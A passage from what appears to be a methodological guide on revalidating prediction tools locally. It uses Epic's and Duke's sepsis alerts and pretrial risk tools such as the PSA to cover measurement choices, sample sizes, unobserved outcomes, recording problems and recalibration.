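This can happen even when developers are honest. They may choose settings that suit the tool, or make sure that staff use it as intended. They can also be candid about a tool's problems, as Helmus and colleagues were about Static-99R's unstable norms. But a court that borrows a tool will rarely have its developers on hand, so their results may come from better conditions than the court can provide. Fazel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to funding, since government agencies pay for most of this research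 and often commission the developers to do it.

The same caution applies to OxRec. Fazel helped develop the tool and co-wrote the Dutch and English studies, and Fazel's department at the University of Oxford took part in the Tajik study. The studies followed published protocols and reported poor calibration openly, which makes them more informative than most in this field. The AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 still need confirmation from researchers who did not help build the tool.

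## Two hospital sepsis alerts that travelled differently

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment improves survival, so many hospitals run software that recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Measuring the accuracy of these alerts is harder than for a tool that scores each person once, because a single stay can produce hundreds of scores and no definitive test shows who has sepsis or when it began. Researchers must choose which patients count as cases and which scores count as predictions, and these choices can change the AUC as much as moving the alert to another hospital.

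Epic Systems, a leading American vendor of electronic health records, offers the Epic Sepsis Model to hospitals that use its software. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, developed Sepsis Watch. Epic's model did much worse in outside tests than Epic had reported, while Sepsis Watch did very well in another health system.

### Epic's result and Michigan's

Epic built the first version of its model from the records of three health systems. It is a regression that turns a patient's characteristics, illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures into a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

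Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model in their own hospital, on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The AUC was 0.63. The model had lost at least half of its advantage over guessing, compared with a median loss of 11% for cardiovascular models.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons why his team measured lower accuracy than Epic did. First, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Second, Epic dated the start of sepsis to when a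 clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

The timing matters because the model uses medications and laboratory results as inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score. A test that counts the higher score credits the model with the doctor's diagnosis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

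### Alerts for each true case

The Michigan results show what an AUC of 0.63 means on a ward. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays and that, at a threshold of 6, the alert had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Applied to all 38,455 stays, those percentages give the following counts.

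| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 838 | 6,106 | 6,944 |
| No alert | 1,700 | 29,811 | 31,511 |
| Total | 2,538 | 35,917 | 38,455 |

There are about 8.3 alerts for each true case (6,944 / 838). A clinician who responds to every alert therefore checks about seven patients without sepsis for each one who has it or will develop it. The alert also misses two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The calculation counts one alert per stay, so the burden is higher if the software repeats its alerts.

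A hospital can change these numbers by choosing a different alert threshold. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organization sets its own threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts. Lowering the threshold also produces more false alerts.

### How much of the gap came from measurement

Two other tests of the first version used the same kind of outcome as Epic, and their results were much closer to Epic's. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom was an Epic employee, used billing codes to test it on 8,206 stays in five Colorado hospitals. They report an AUC of 0.73, but their other figures imply that this is for a yes-or-no alert at a threshold of 5, so the full score probably ranked patients somewhat better. A later study by Cull and colleagues, also based on diagnosis codes, found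 an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

These results suggest that measurement explains a large part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. Epic's figure is still not a good guide for a hospital that wants early warning. In Colorado, the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Staff may already have noticed many of the patients the model identified.

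A second Michigan study measured the effect of timing more directly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

Timing has just as large an effect on the number of false alarms. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model's first version raised an alert in 7,183 of them. Sepsis began within six hours after the alert in 550 of those visits, so staff saw 13 alerts for each true case. Counting every alerted patient who had sepsis at any point in the stay raises the number of true cases to 2,253 and lowers the ratio to about three alerts for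 each. But half of those 2,253 alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Differences between hospitals

The model's accuracy also varied widely within a single study, so measurement does not explain everything. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a test on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, in which AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

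Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from the researchers. In these results, the link between sepsis rate and AUC depends heavily on two hospitals, where about 12% of patients had sepsis and the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56. The two hospitals with the lowest sepsis rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, each had an AUC of 0.72. There is little pattern between these extremes. One hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUC of 0.70 and another with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60, so an administrator could not have predicted a hospital's AUC from its sepsis rate alone.

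Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70) for the first sepsis model. This average combines the nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and omits the 0.83 from Cull and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the disappointing results. The spread of the 11 results implies a prediction interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.79 for the AUC at another hospital using similar methods.

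Epic's figures were more optimistic for some of its tools than for others. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own. For the index that predicts death within a year, the AUC fell from 0.89 in Epic's tests to 0.76 in outside ones, and for the model of missed appointments it fell from 0.77 to 0.62. A hospital that had good results with one of these tools would have had little reason to expect the same from another.

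### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression, and Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the old one had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Because they used the same patients and the same definition of sepsis for both, this is good evidence that the new version is better.

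The results are weaker evidence that a hospital can install the new version and trust it, because all four health systems had retrained the model first and still needed very different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan's staff would then see about eight alerts for each true case, much as before, but the alert would catch 60% of cases instead of a third. Staff at Oregon Health & Science University would see about four alerts for each true case.

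The AUCs also leave out some patients whom the model can't help. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

It is less clear whether the new version warns doctors before they suspect sepsis themselves. Wong and colleagues found that AUCs dropped only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when they counted scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues, who tested a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, also conclude that accuracy held up before treatment. Their results support this for antibiotics and blood cultures under the Sepsis-3 definition, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first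 lactate order.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is a deep-learning model that combines fixed facts about a patient, such as age, with changing ones, such as vital signs and medications. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a team from several professions at Duke designed a routine for using it in the emergency department, and the software updated each patient's risk every hour. The Duke group had tested the model on its own patients, including some from a later period, and published the results in Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*.

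*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then tested the model at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, using records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a much narrower spread than Epic's first version had across nine hospitals.

Sepsis Watch moved successfully from an academic centre to community emergency departments, and an emergency department elsewhere could reasonably take this as a reason to test it. But all four sites belong to one health system, so the model made only one move between organizations. Five authors had also worked on Duke's 2020 study, so the test was not fully independent.

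Despite the high AUCs, most patients flagged at a typical threshold would not have sepsis. The researchers report that the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252.

The test used stored records, so it could not show whether Summa's staff would respond to alerts in time or whether patients would benefit. Duke's routine for handling alerts may matter as much as the model, and a hospital that adopts the software has to create its own routine.

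### Why 0.63 and 0.96 are not comparable

In several tests of Epic's models, the AUC changed substantially when researchers kept the hospital and model the same and changed only how they measured accuracy or which patients they included. The gap between Michigan's 0.63 and Summa's 0.906 to 0.960 therefore does not by itself show that Duke built a far better model. The Mass General Brigham figures use the Sepsis-3 definition except where the table states otherwise.

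| Model and place | Change in the test | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | Only scores from before treatment | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | CDC's definition of sepsis instead of one based on Medicare's | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | Only scores from before the first lactate order | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham | Only patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.89 | 0.75 |
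| Version 2, Tufts Medicine | One result per prediction instead of one per patient | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Version 2, Tufts Medicine | One result per prediction, with repeat alerts silenced | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Patient mix is probably an important reason for the gap. The Summa study included everyone who came to the emergency department. Most of these patients have minor problems and go home. The Michigan study included only hospitalized patients, who are sicker and more alike, and so harder to rank by risk. At Mass General Brigham, counting only patients admitted through the emergency department lowered the AUC by 0.14.

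The choice of sepsis definition can raise or lower the AUC. The Michigan team based its definition on Medicare's, and when Dutta and colleagues tried three definitions at Mass General Brigham, one of that kind gave the highest AUC. So using clinical criteria instead of billing codes does not by itself explain Michigan's low result.

The last two rows come from Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the new version without retraining it. The usual method counts each patient once. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For patients without sepsis, they took the highest score from the whole stay. This method discards false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off earlier. Patients without sepsis also tend to have short stays, so they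 have less time to reach a high score.

In the second method, the researchers checked each hour of the stay to see whether patients with high scores developed sepsis in the next eight hours. By this measure, staff would see about 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when each patient counted once. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours made the ranking even worse, because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one. When Wong and colleagues judged individual predictions over a four-hour period, the AUCs fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.86, so the size of the drop depends on the details of the method.

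Some of the difference between the two tools is probably real. Dutta and colleagues cite a test in one emergency department in which Epic's first version had an AUC of 0.77 and its second 0.90. That setting is much closer to Summa's. The results suggest that the first version was weaker than Sepsis Watch, though by less than the Michigan figure implies, and that the second may be nearly as good. To rank the tools properly, researchers would have to run both on the same patients, with one definition of sepsis and one rule for which scores count.

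### Adoption before independent testing

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it when the Michigan results appeared in June 2021. Hospitals already using Epic's records software could add the model without buying a separate product. Epic also gave them an AUC that looked respectable, but it did not measure how often the model would alert doctors to sepsis they had not already recognised.

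The first version stayed in use after the Michigan results. The Houston hospitals switched it on eighteen months later, in December 2022. More than 100 health care organizations were still using it in August 2025, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues.

None of these tests shows that the first version harmed patients or failed to help them. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital started using alerts based on that version. But they compared periods before and after the alerts were introduced, and they identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if no more patients had survived.

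The second version also spread before outside researchers had tested it in several health systems. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but Wong and colleagues did not publish the first such test until February 2026. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson cited that test as evidence for the current model and said Epic already advises customers to validate and customize such tools locally.

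## Running a local revalidation

Before a hospital or court tests a tool on its own people, it has to decide whom to include, which events to count and for how long. In the sepsis studies, changing the definition of sepsis or the time window moved the AUC by roughly 0.1. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the outcomes may favour the tool without meaning to, so it is safer to write them into a protocol first. Riley and colleagues give a procedure for medical models that courts can follow with few changes.

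### Planning the test

The protocol should begin with the decision the tool will inform and the level of risk at which that decision changes. Riley and colleagues recommend choosing this threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients, and testing a range if no single threshold would suit everyone. A court that uses the PSA can start from its own matrix. If a score of 5 leads to supervision and a score of 4 does not, the test has to measure how often people fail on each side of that cutoff. The court also has to state what failure rate would justify supervision and what result would lead it to adjust or reject the tool.

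The next choice is which event to count as reoffending. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2023) tested the PSA in Sonoma County. Of 1,761 releases, 47.5% were followed by a new arrest before the case ended, 17.4% by an arrest with charges and 12.8% by an arrest with a conviction. The AUC was 0.73 for new arrests but 0.66 for the other two. Incomplete court records explain some of the gap, but a judge who hears that nearly half of such defendants "reoffend" still needs to know which event was counted.

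The local definition of the outcome should normally match the one the developers used. Otherwise a poor result could come from either the tool or the definition, as in the English test of OxRec that counted police suspicions instead of convictions. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes a new English test that avoids this problem. It covers people released between 2008 and 2021 and defines violent reoffending consistently with the original Swedish study.

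Follow-up has to be long enough for the events to happen. The Sonoma researchers could use only cases that had closed within their 18-month window, which favoured cases that closed quickly. An analyst can reduce this bias by choosing people arrested long enough ago that nearly all their cases have closed, though the data will then be older.

The sample should consist of the people the tool will score, ideally everyone who came through the court or hospital in a recent, ordinary period. Sonoma's period included the pandemic, when many people who would normally have had a risk assessment went home without one, so the researchers warn that their sample probably differs from the usual population.

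The analyst then scores each person as staff would. A model meant for use before surgery can use only what doctors know before surgery. A court should use the criminal record as it stood on the day of the assessment, not a version corrected later. Riley and colleagues advise using software instead of calculating each prediction by hand. The analyst should follow the developers' rule for handling missing predictors. If the developers didn't specify one, the analyst should try several plausible rules and report how much the results change.

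### Measuring performance

After matching predictions to outcomes, the analyst measures calibration and discrimination, with a confidence interval for each figure. For calibration, Riley and colleagues recommend the O/E ratio, the slope and a smooth curve over the whole range of predictions. Many researchers instead sort people into ten groups by predicted risk and plot one point per group, which can hide errors. In the heart attack model, nine of the ten groups had predictions below 20% and the last averaged about 40%, so the plot would have missed the higher predictions, where the model was most wrong. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a common check, also depends on arbitrary groups, and it does not measure the size of the error.

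For the PSA and similar tools, the analyst can report the failure rate at each score and compare it with the rate the court has been relying on.

Those rates are also enough to calculate net benefit. Suppose a court would accept two unnecessary supervision orders for each defendant who would otherwise miss court, which is a threshold of one in three. In the New Mexico figures from Severson and colleagues, 1,714 of 10,871 defendants scored 5 or 6 for missed court dates. About 868 of them missed court and 846 did not, so supervising that group has a net benefit of (868 − 846/2) / 10,871 = 0.041. Starting at a score of 4 raises it to 0.046, because 36.7% of people with a 4 missed court, slightly more than the threshold. Supervising everybody has a net benefit of −0.13. A court with this threshold should therefore start supervision at 4.

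The analyst should repeat these measurements for groups such as women and ethnic minorities, and each group needs enough events of its own. In Sonoma, about 120 of the 1,761 releases involved Black defendants, too few to test the tool separately for them.

Riley and colleagues recommend following the TRIPOD checklist, a standard list of what a prediction study should disclose, in the final report. They also recommend reporting the distribution of predicted risks, which later analysts need to plan their own samples.

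### How many people a test needs

A common rule is that a validation needs at least 100 people who have the event. It comes partly from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which tested six models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) considers this only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the population. It suggests choosing the widest confidence interval acceptable for the decision and calculating the sample size needed to achieve it.

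For the O/E ratio, the formula is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where N is the number of people, φ is the expected base rate and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. The 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by exp(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by it.

Suppose 10% of people have the event and the tool is right on average, so the ratio is 1. The hospital wants to know the true rate to within about two percentage points, so the interval for the ratio should run from 0.82 to 1.22. The logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2, so SE has to be 0.2 / 1.96 = 0.102. The formula gives N = 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.102²), or about 865 people, of whom 86 or 87 would have the event.

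| People | Events | 95% interval for the O/E ratio | True rate if the tool predicts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.56 to 1.80 | 5.6% to 18.0% |
| 865 | 86 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 8.2% to 12.2% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.88 to 1.14 | 8.8% to 11.4% |
| 3,458 | 346 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 9.0% to 11.1% |

A test with ten events is nearly useless. Even if the ratio of predicted to observed events were exactly 1, the tool could still, in the long run, predict almost twice as many events as occur, or little more than half as many.

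Other measures need larger samples. If the same tool has an AUC of 0.70, the formula that Riley and colleagues use for the AUC gives a sample size of about 1,150 people for an interval of 0.65 to 0.75. The calibration slope needs about 3,900 people for an interval of 0.85 to 1.15, assuming that the predicted log-odds follow a bell curve among people with the event and among people without it. The analyst should plan for the largest of these numbers or accept an imprecise estimate of at least one measure.

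Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do. They calculate that a new test needs 423 people for the O/E ratio, 347 for the AUC and 949 for the slope, so the study should have at least 949 people, with 408 events. If 5% of records will be incomplete, it should recruit 999. Anyone who copies the software command printed in the article needs to change one setting to get the stated 423 for the O/E ratio. The command sets the interval's width to 0.12, which would take about 1,400 people, while 423 corresponds to a width of 0.22.

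An institution that can only use the records it already has can also use these calculations to estimate in advance how wide the intervals will be, and then decide whether the data are worth buying or cleaning.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A large sample does not correct for missing outcomes that differ from the recorded ones. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of the people the tool scores. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as its example.

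Suppose a tool gives 500 defendants a low score, meaning a 10% risk of missing court, and 500 a high score, meaning a 40% risk. Both figures are correct. Half of the high-scoring group have relatives who will bring them to court. The judge can see this, but the tool does not record it. Their risk is 20%, and the other half's is 60%. The judge releases everyone except the defendants with a 60% risk.

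| | If everyone were released | Among those the judge releases |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 50 of 500 miss court (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| High score, with family support | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| High score, without it | 150 of 250 (60%) | Unknown |
| All high scores | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A revalidation would find that the tool overpredicts and ranks people only slightly better than chance. If the court then lowered its risk estimate for high scorers to 20% and released everyone on that basis, 40% of them would miss court. If judges detained the wrong people, the revalidation could instead overstate the risk.

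Every remedy requires assumptions except reporting the full range of possible rates. If none of the 250 detained people would have missed court, the missed-court rate for high scores is 10%. If all of them would have, it is 60%. That range is often too wide to guide a decision.

Analysts can instead give more weight to released people who resemble the detained ones. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the judge and the outcome, and if judges release at least some people of every kind. It fails in the example because the records omit family support, so the estimate would still be 20%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard adjustments often fail even when the records are complete. For instance, if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, no released defendants are similar enough to use for comparison.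 The paper proposes using consistent expert decisions as a substitute for the missing outcomes. This assumes that the judges agree because they are right, not because they share a mistake.

A third approach uses differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so outcomes among people released by lenient judges help estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released more people. Suppose another judge in the example released 450 of the 500 high-scoring people, including 200 without family support. About 38% of those released would miss court, close to the true 40%. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes. The method requires that judges affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people,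 so its results would be misleading if lenient judges also ordered more court reminders. It also needs some judges who release almost everyone, and a small county may have none.

Hospitals can usually observe the outcome, but treatment may have changed it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 200 patients each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk, and 20 have a heart attack instead of 40, so the O/E ratio is 0.5. If the hospital lowers the predictions to 10% and doctors therefore stop treating patients like these, 40 in every 200 will have a heart attack.

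An analyst could test the model only on untreated patients, assuming that the records show why doctors left them untreated. The analyst could also add back the events that treatment prevented, as estimated from clinical trials, which assumes that the treatment works equally well locally. The simplest option is to state that the test measures risk under current care, but doctors then cannot read the result as a patient's risk without treatment.

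Pretrial supervision creates the same difficulty among released defendants, and judges in New Mexico ordered it for 39.4% of the sample.

### What poor records cost New Mexico

The 2025 New Mexico study shows how records can limit a revalidation before any of these problems arise. The state courts supplied 53,268 potential cases from six districts, but Severson and colleagues could use only 10,872 of them, from two districts.

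Most of the loss came from jail records. To know whether someone had a chance to miss court, the researchers needed to know when that person left jail. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and for 50% to 60% in some counties. Many of the available logs were handwritten or badly scanned, so software could not read them. One county had nearly all its logs, but the researchers still found hundreds of cases with wrong dates or incomplete entries.

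Leaving out four districts removed about 35,000 cases, and another 7,300 were lost within the remaining two. In those two, the researchers also dropped people who stayed in jail throughout or whose cases closed within three days of release. About three-quarters of the final sample came from one district.

The excluded places differed from the included ones. In one excluded district, 24% of defendants had the PSA's violence flag, compared with 13% of the final sample. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the places where the tool flags the most defendants for violence.

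Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the final sample. The remaining records included 2,528 Hispanic defendants, 958 white, 275 American Indian and 78 Black. The researchers did not test whether the PSA works equally well across these groups. Even if they had, the results might not have applied to the full sample, because the people with recorded race or ethnicity may differ from the rest.

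The researchers checked the outcomes by looking up court records themselves and comparing them with the state's database. The two agreed in 99% of cases on missed court dates, 92.7% on new criminal activity and 95.7% on new violence. Only about 6% of defendants had a new violent event, so a disagreement on violence in 4.3% of cases is large compared with the number of events.

The text describes the sample as limited to released defendants, but a table lists only 83.4% of defendants as released. This may be a recording error. If the other 1,800 people were in jail, they could not have missed court, and the share of released defendants who missed court would be about 29% instead of the reported 24%.

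Before commissioning a study, a court can check for such problems cheaply by tracing a hundred recent cases from booking to closure. This would show whether release dates, outcomes and demographic details are recorded and consistent.

### Who requires revalidation, and how often

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019) requires every local agency that uses a pretrial risk tool to validate it at least once every three years. The original deadline for the first validation was January 2021, but the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page gives it as July 2021. The agency must use its own most recent data or, if those are unavailable, data from a similar jurisdiction in California. It must also publish the tool's factors and weights along with the validation studies, which rules out tools whose developers keep the formula secret.

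The law defines "validate" as using scientifically accepted methods to measure a tool's accuracy and reliability, and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. It sets no minimum accuracy or sample size and does not mention calibration, so an agency can comply by publishing a poor result. The law also does not define "similar jurisdiction", although two districts in one state can have very different failure rates at the same PSA score.

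Elsewhere the duty is often professional rather than legal. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) represents the offices that assess and supervise defendants before trial. Its *Pretrial Standards* (2024) call for validated assessments and regular measurement of the pretrial system's performance. In a separate statement on bias, NAPSA recommends transparent, not-for-profit, locally validated tools and encourages researchers to look for racial and gender disparities in every validation.

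Severson and colleagues recommend retesting every two years. Neither their paper nor the California law gives a reason for the choice of interval, and a small county may not collect enough events in that time. A county with 300 releases a year and a base rate of 10% would take about three years to reach the 865 people needed for a reasonable estimate of the O/E ratio, and 13 years to reach the 3,900 needed for the slope. Such a county can combine its data with its neighbours', but should check that failure rates at each score are similar before treating the combined result as local. It should also retest sooner if police, courts or record systems change substantially.

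### Recognising a weak study

A study can meet a legal duty without being informative. One warning sign is a favourable conclusion based on the AUC alone, especially when the researchers replace the number with a label. The New Mexico and California researchers both cite a 2013 scale by Desmarais and Singh, but an AUC of 0.68 is "fair" in New Mexico's version and "good" in California's. A statistically significant link between scores and outcomes adds little, because in a large sample even a weak tool will have one, as will a tool whose predictions are double the actual rates.

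Readers should also look for the number of events, which researchers sometimes omit when they report the number of people. The Judicial Council of California's statewide *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) started with 134,253 assessed bookings and could use 23,353. It presented general results for any tool with more than 200 people. At Sonoma's conviction rate of 12.8%, about 26 of 200 people would have new convictions. An O/E ratio of 1 would then have an interval from 0.70 to 1.44, which is too wide for a court to judge whether its risk estimates were right.

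A study can have plenty of events and a respectable AUC without testing the tool at the threshold in use. Riley and colleagues' model of breast cancer recurrence had an AUC of 0.71 at five years, but at thresholds below 38%, using it was no better than treating every patient. A hospital that offers treatment at a 20% risk would gain nothing from the model, and would learn this only from a study that reported net benefit at 20%.

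## Choosing whether to recalibrate, rebuild or reject a tool

When revalidated locally, a tool often ranks people tolerably well but overestimates or underestimates their risks. The adopter can keep the tool, adjust it, replace it or do without one. Larger changes can correct more faults, but they need more local data and are more likely to fit chance patterns in it.

| Option | What it can repair | Local data it needs | How it can fail |
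|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool | Nothing | A revalidation with narrow enough intervals | A small study may have missed an error |
| Shift the intercept | Risks that are too high or low on average | Everyone's predicted risk and the total number of events | Predictions can stay too extreme or too timid |
| Change intercept and slope | The average and the spread of the risks | Each person's prediction and outcome | Ranking stays as poor as before |
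| Re-estimate the weights | Ranking, if the predictors work differently here | Many events for every predictor | The new weights fit chance patterns |
| Build a local model | Missing predictors or an unsuitable outcome | All of the above, new predictors and a later test sample | Overfitting, cost and delay |
| Use no tool | Harm from misleading predictions | Evidence about decisions made without it | Unaided decisions may be worse |

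Before choosing, the adopter should find out whether the fault lies in the records or the scoring. Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues (2024) report in *Never Going to Let You Down* that the Level of Service tools, the family that includes the LSI-R, had an AUC of 0.77 in the original Canadian sample, 0.69 in other Canadian samples and 0.61 in the United States. The reviewers who gathered the later figures blamed poorer staff training and scattered criminal records in the United States. Hamilton and colleagues think this explanation ignores differences in population, law and policing. The disagreement matters to the adopter because new weights can't correct careless scoring.

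### Shifting the intercept

The smallest adjustment adds the same number to everyone's log-odds. In the hypothetical Town A, where the tool was built, 40% of people have the event. In Town B, 10% do. If only the base rate differs, the shift is the difference between the two base rates on the log-odds scale:

ln(0.10 / 0.90) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −2.20 + 0.41 = −1.79

Subtracting 1.79 from the log-odds divides the odds by six. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, which become 1/6, or a risk of about 14%. The same shift turns the tool's Town A risks into the rates that occur in Town B.

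The same subtraction can make an accurate tool inaccurate. Suppose a different tool puts people into two groups with risks of 55% and 5%, and both figures are right in both towns. Town B has fewer events only because fewer of its people are in the high-risk group.

| Predicted risk | Town A: people | Town A: events | Town B: people | Town B: events | Town B: risk after subtracting 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
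| 55% | 700 | 385 | 100 | 55 | 17% |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 900 | 45 | 0.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.5% on average |

The unadjusted tool predicts exactly 100 events in Town B. The adjusted tool predicts about 25, because the predictors already reflect the lower base rate and the subtraction adjusts for it a second time.

A safer method is to run the tool on local people and find the shift that makes the predicted number of events match the observed number. That shift is −1.79 for the first tool and zero for the second. The analyst needs to know how many events occurred but not who had them, so a court that can't link its records can still make this correction.

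The method depends on an accurate local count. If Town B's rate is low because clerks fail to record missed hearings, the adjusted tool will predict too few of them. A rate based on ten events is also too uncertain to justify adjusting the tool.

### Correcting the slope as well

An intercept shift can't help when the errors at high and low risk cancel out. The earlier hypothetical model with three levels of risk predicted 10%, 30% and 50% in its new setting, where the observed rates were 20%, 30% and 40%. The average was already right, so the best intercept shift is zero. The analyst has to fit two numbers:

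new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here b, the calibration slope, is about 0.45, and a is about −0.44. The predictions become 19%, 31% and 39%. The Dutch correction to OxRec worked in much the same way. Neither correction changes the AUC.

Slopes can also differ between counties in the same state that use the same tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research* summarizes tests of the PSA in two Washington State counties. Each extra point on the failure-to-appear scale raised the chance of missing court by 22% in Pierce County and by 48% in Thurston County. If Thurston adopted Pierce's failure rates and only shifted them up or down, it would understate the difference between its low and high scorers.

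### What updating did for cardiovascular models

*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* describes how the Tufts researchers tested these adjustments on the models they had matched to clinical trials. They first shifted each model's intercept, then corrected the intercept and slope together, then re-estimated every weight while keeping the original predictors. After each step they recalculated net benefit at thresholds of half the event rate, the event rate and twice the event rate.

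| Version of the model | Validations with no harm at any of the three thresholds (of 132) |
|---|---|
| Original | 22 (17%) |
| Intercept corrected | 53 (40%) |
| Intercept and slope corrected | 87 (66%) |
| All weights re-estimated | No further improvement |

After the intercept was corrected, no model did harm at a threshold equal to the event rate. Correcting the intercept shifts a model's predictions so that this threshold falls near the middle of them, where even a mediocre model can help.

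Decisions at more extreme thresholds depend on the spread of the predictions. In the earlier example with a 10% event rate and a 5% treatment threshold, a model with the right average but a slope of 0.6 would predict a 4% risk for patients whose true risk is nearly 6%, so they would go untreated. For models of first cardiovascular events, correcting the intercept alone did little to reduce harm at the two extreme thresholds.

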